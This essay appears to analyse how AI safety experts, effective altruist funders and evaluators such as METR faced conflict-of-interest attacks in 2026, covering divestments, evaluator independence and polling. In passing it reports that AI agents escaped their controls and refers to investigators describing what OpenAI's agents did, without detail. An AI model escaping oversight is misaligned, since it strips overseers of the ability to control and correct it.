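But much of what AI safety experts provide is closer to testimony. When METR and Redwood describe what OpenAI's agents did, most readers can't inspect the records and have to decide how far to believe the investigators. The investigators' interests are then relevant, just as a jury is entitled to know who is paying an expert witness. Those interests affect how much checking the testimony needs, though they don't settle whether it is true.

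The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* shows how far critics can stretch the conflict-of-interest test. The October 2026 article connected the Hugging Face investigators to effective altruism through former employers, a marriage and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. It identified no error in their report and conceded that their allies' recommendations "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk", but still questioned their motives.

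Some of these ties matter more than others. The article reported that one METR investigator, Ajeya Cotra, used to work at Coefficient Giving and is married to Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee. Readers of a report about Anthropic's main rival might reasonably want to know that. A forum account shows only that someone has been interested in effective altruism, and divesting or resigning could not remove that tie.

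A fair test would also cover the critics. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quoted a Democratic donor who called effective altruists' beliefs "crazy" and dangerous, and identified the donor only as a tech entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company.

### Whether conceding brought more attacks

The attacks multiplied in the autumn of 2026. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. From the left, Jacobin complained in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money increasingly went to other effective altruists.

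Bass is the best evidence for the view that the concessions caused the attacks, because he built his case on the couple's own remedy. The rest of the timing suggests another cause. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and within days Trump was calling fears of AI a hoax. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, thought opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit worries about AI before Congress could turn them into law. They would have had that motive even if Moskovitz had kept all his shares.

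Refusing to concede also drew criticism. Dario and Daniela Amodei have both played down their connection to effective altruism, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, accused Anthropic of hiding an obvious link. It pointed out that Dario was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and had once shared a house with Karnofsky.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity vested, even though he had a financial reason to stay quiet a little longer. This sacrifice made it hard to accuse him of greed, but it did not protect him from criticism of his ideological ties. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt but presented his resignation as part of a media strategy by an ideological network Coxon had belonged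 to before he joined the AI companies.

### Fact, principle and agenda

People arguing over whether funders and experts "conceded" are conflating three things. One is admitting that a conflict existed or, more seriously, that it changed someone's judgment. Another is accepting that funding ties are a fair reason to doubt an expert. The third is dropping a cause because other people dislike it.

| Step | Fact | Principle | Agenda |
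|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks gives up his Gray Swan shares | An appearance only | Yes, for his own shares | No |
| Moskovitz and Tuna donate their Anthropic stake | A "perception" only | Partly | No |
| Karnofsky moves to Carnegie | Yes, he called his conflict significant | Yes | No |
| Good Ventures cuts some causes | No | No | Yes, partly reversed |
| Open Philanthropy seeks more AI donors | Concentration and blind spots | Yes, it said donors' identity affects who listens | No |
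| METR declines some gifts | No | Yes | No |

Nobody in the table admitted that money had changed their judgment. Karnofsky came closest, but he admitted only that he had a conflict of interest.

The concession of principle was broader and has had more consequences. Open Philanthropy treated it as practical advice for grantees that want to be heard. A forum commenter quoted in Transformer similarly warned that critics could portray groups funded by AI wealth as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Neither claimed that such suspicions are always fair. But once experts present their independence as a reason to believe them, critics can check whether they are independent.

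The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a letter asking AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applied that standard to the twelve organisations and asked who funded them. He found considerable effective altruist funding and people moving between their boards and staff, such as a METR board member who had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The evaluators can't easily call the question illegitimate, having raised it themselves. But they were right to raise it, because an evaluator that asked for trust while refusing to discuss its independence would deserve less of it.

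The principle can also hurt grantees that don't share the funder's politics. The conservative Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash* listed two Coefficient Giving grants, totaling $976,000, to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The foundation says it takes money from both left and right, which is roughly what a group worried about dependence should do, but the article counted some of that money against it.

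Of these steps, dropping a controversial cause achieved the least. Good Ventures withdrew from shrimp welfare in 2024, partly to have fewer controversies to defend. Two years later, according to Curi and Caputo, a Trump political adviser accused effective altruism in a memo of putting "shrimp over families" and "possible machine minds over Americans". The memo was about the whole movement, so one foundation's withdrawal could never have fully prevented such criticism. Even in a friendly interview, Smith asked Berger about supporting shrimp welfare. Berger did not mention the withdrawal. He said that being weird was a drawback but that backing unpopular causes with strong ethical arguments was a healthy role for philanthropy.

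Others in the movement have also stopped retreating. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the scrutiny was a chance to open up, and stressed that global health had long received much more of the movement's money than AI. That may be true over the years, but AI safety was due to receive about half of Coefficient Giving's funding in 2026. In October, the philosopher Peter Singer answered the administration with the movement's record of saving lives. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good reply to an attack on the movement's values, but it doesn't address the question of who owns Anthropic shares.

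### What else changed at the same time

By the autumn of 2026 more Americans were listening to warnings about AI. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi cited the pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought AI was very or somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival. Shor also found that the issue's prominence had grown as much in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

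These polls measured fear of AI, not trust in the people warning about it. A voter can believe that AI is dangerous and also that METR is beholden to Anthropic. Thezvi attributed the change to the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and doubted that all of it would hold up.

The attack would have made the experts more believable regardless of who funded them, because they had warned for years that AI agents might escape their controls, and some then did. When Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's early bets looked "quite prescient", he was referring to events rather than ethics policies.

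Congress paid attention to people who had taken none of these steps. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development halted, planned to meet one representative in Washington and ended up answering questions from about six, according to an interview thezvi quoted. The institute gained this access without divesting from anything or changing its name, but the comparison is rough because the institute had fewer ties to the AI companies to begin with.

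Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers plan. Its entries from late November and 1 December concern Google, Nvidia's chips and the companies that sell technology to the Department of Homeland Security. Bass had called for a congressional investigation of Anthropic's finances. If none happens, the election may be a better explanation than anything the funders did.

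The steps were also hard to see. Moskovitz had not announced his transfer in mid-2025, so it can have led few people to trust him more at the time, and even close observers of Anthropic missed Matheny's resignation for months. The people who took the most steps were often those who had faced the most criticism, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the steps caused the criticism.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems by showing people the same METR finding with different accounts of its funding, in which the donor owns Anthropic shares, has moved them to his foundation, or has sold them. The trials with doctors and drug companies used a similar design. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI safety, so there is no good estimate yet of how much trust any of these steps gained.
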